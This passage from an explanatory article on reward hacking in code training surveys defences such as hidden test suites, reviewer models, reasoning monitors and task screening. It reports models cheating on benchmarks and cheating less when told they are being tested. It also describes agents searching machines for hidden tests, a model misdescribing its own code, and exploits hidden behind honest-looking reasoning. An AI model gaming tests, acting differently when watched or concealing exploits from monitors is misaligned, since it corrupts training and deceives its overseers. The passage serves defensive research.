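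Some models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it into cheating. Adding a line that said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate to 7%. The same line only reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's rate from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in a real coding benchmark task. These results are tentative and come from a few days' work, but they suggest that a low cheating rate on a benchmark doesn't guarantee honest behaviour on training problems.

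### Defences that fit rejection sampling

The simplest defence is to hide the tests while the model writes its programs, so that it can't special-case their inputs. This works less well with public problem sets, whose tests the model may have memorised. With agents, the trainer also has to keep the tests off the machine until the run ends, since some of Gui's models searched for them. Clean environments help, but the Qwen team found that agents could still discover shortcuts nobody had anticipated.

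A trainer can also show the model one test suite and use a second, hidden suite to decide which programs to accept. The second suite must provide information that the first lacks. For task 11, a single new string would catch the program that stores three answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that the record of a training run cannot expose exploits if the original verifier is its only source of information about correctness. The same record could come from a run in which every passing program is correct or from one in which some are exploits, and more detailed logs don't resolve this ambiguity.

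A copied fix that works will pass even a good second suite. Over several rounds, selection will also favour any exploit that passes both suites. A trainer who wants to measure exploitation therefore needs another set of tests that never affects selection.

People or models can also review the passing programs. The evaluation group METR read unusually high-scoring runs and then every run on the affected tasks (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). For tasks scored only as pass or fail, no run stood out by its score, so METR had another model flag suspicious runs. Both methods raised many false alarms.

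False alarms matter less in rejection sampling because they only remove genuine solutions, which the trainer can often replace. Suppose 2% of passing programs are exploits, and a reviewer flags 90% of the exploits and 5% of the genuine solutions. Removing every flagged program cuts the share of exploits to 0.2%, although nearly three quarters of the programs removed are genuine solutions. The remaining exploits are the ones the reviewer can't recognise, and the model may produce more of them in the next round.

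Reviewers can miss exploits even when they look closely. Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspection and model judges can both be unreliable, and instead plants exploits in tasks so that software can detect their use. Fable 5.2's flagged runs looked like false alarms when peralice first skimmed them, because the model had misdescribed its own code.

Reading the model's reasoning can help catch exploits, but filtering on it could also remove honest programs with suspicious reasoning, like those in the GPT-4o-mini experiment. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding that only 72% of exploits come with an explicit rationale. In some of Golechha and colleagues' runs, models used an exploit while their reasoning described an honest solution. Repeatedly selecting for innocent-looking reasoning might make this mismatch more common.

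*The Verification Horizon* reports the largest measured improvement, though with reinforcement learning rather than rejection sampling. The Qwen team used two defences: an agent that screened out tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests, and a monitor that checked each run's commands, file access and edits for shortcuts. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks the model solved by exploitation fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share it solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If the two shares add up to the total, the overall pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so a trainer who looked only at the pass rate would have thought the defences had made the model worse.

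These figures don't show how much each defence contributed. The screening agent also made mistakes in judging whether a task's tests matched its instructions. Its best-balanced version had a precision of 76% and a recall of 87% against human labels. A monitor of this kind could filter rejection-sampling data before fine-tuning, since it needs only the record of each run. The Qwen team expects any fixed check to lose its value as models improve, so a trainer would have to look for new exploits in the accepted programs after each round.
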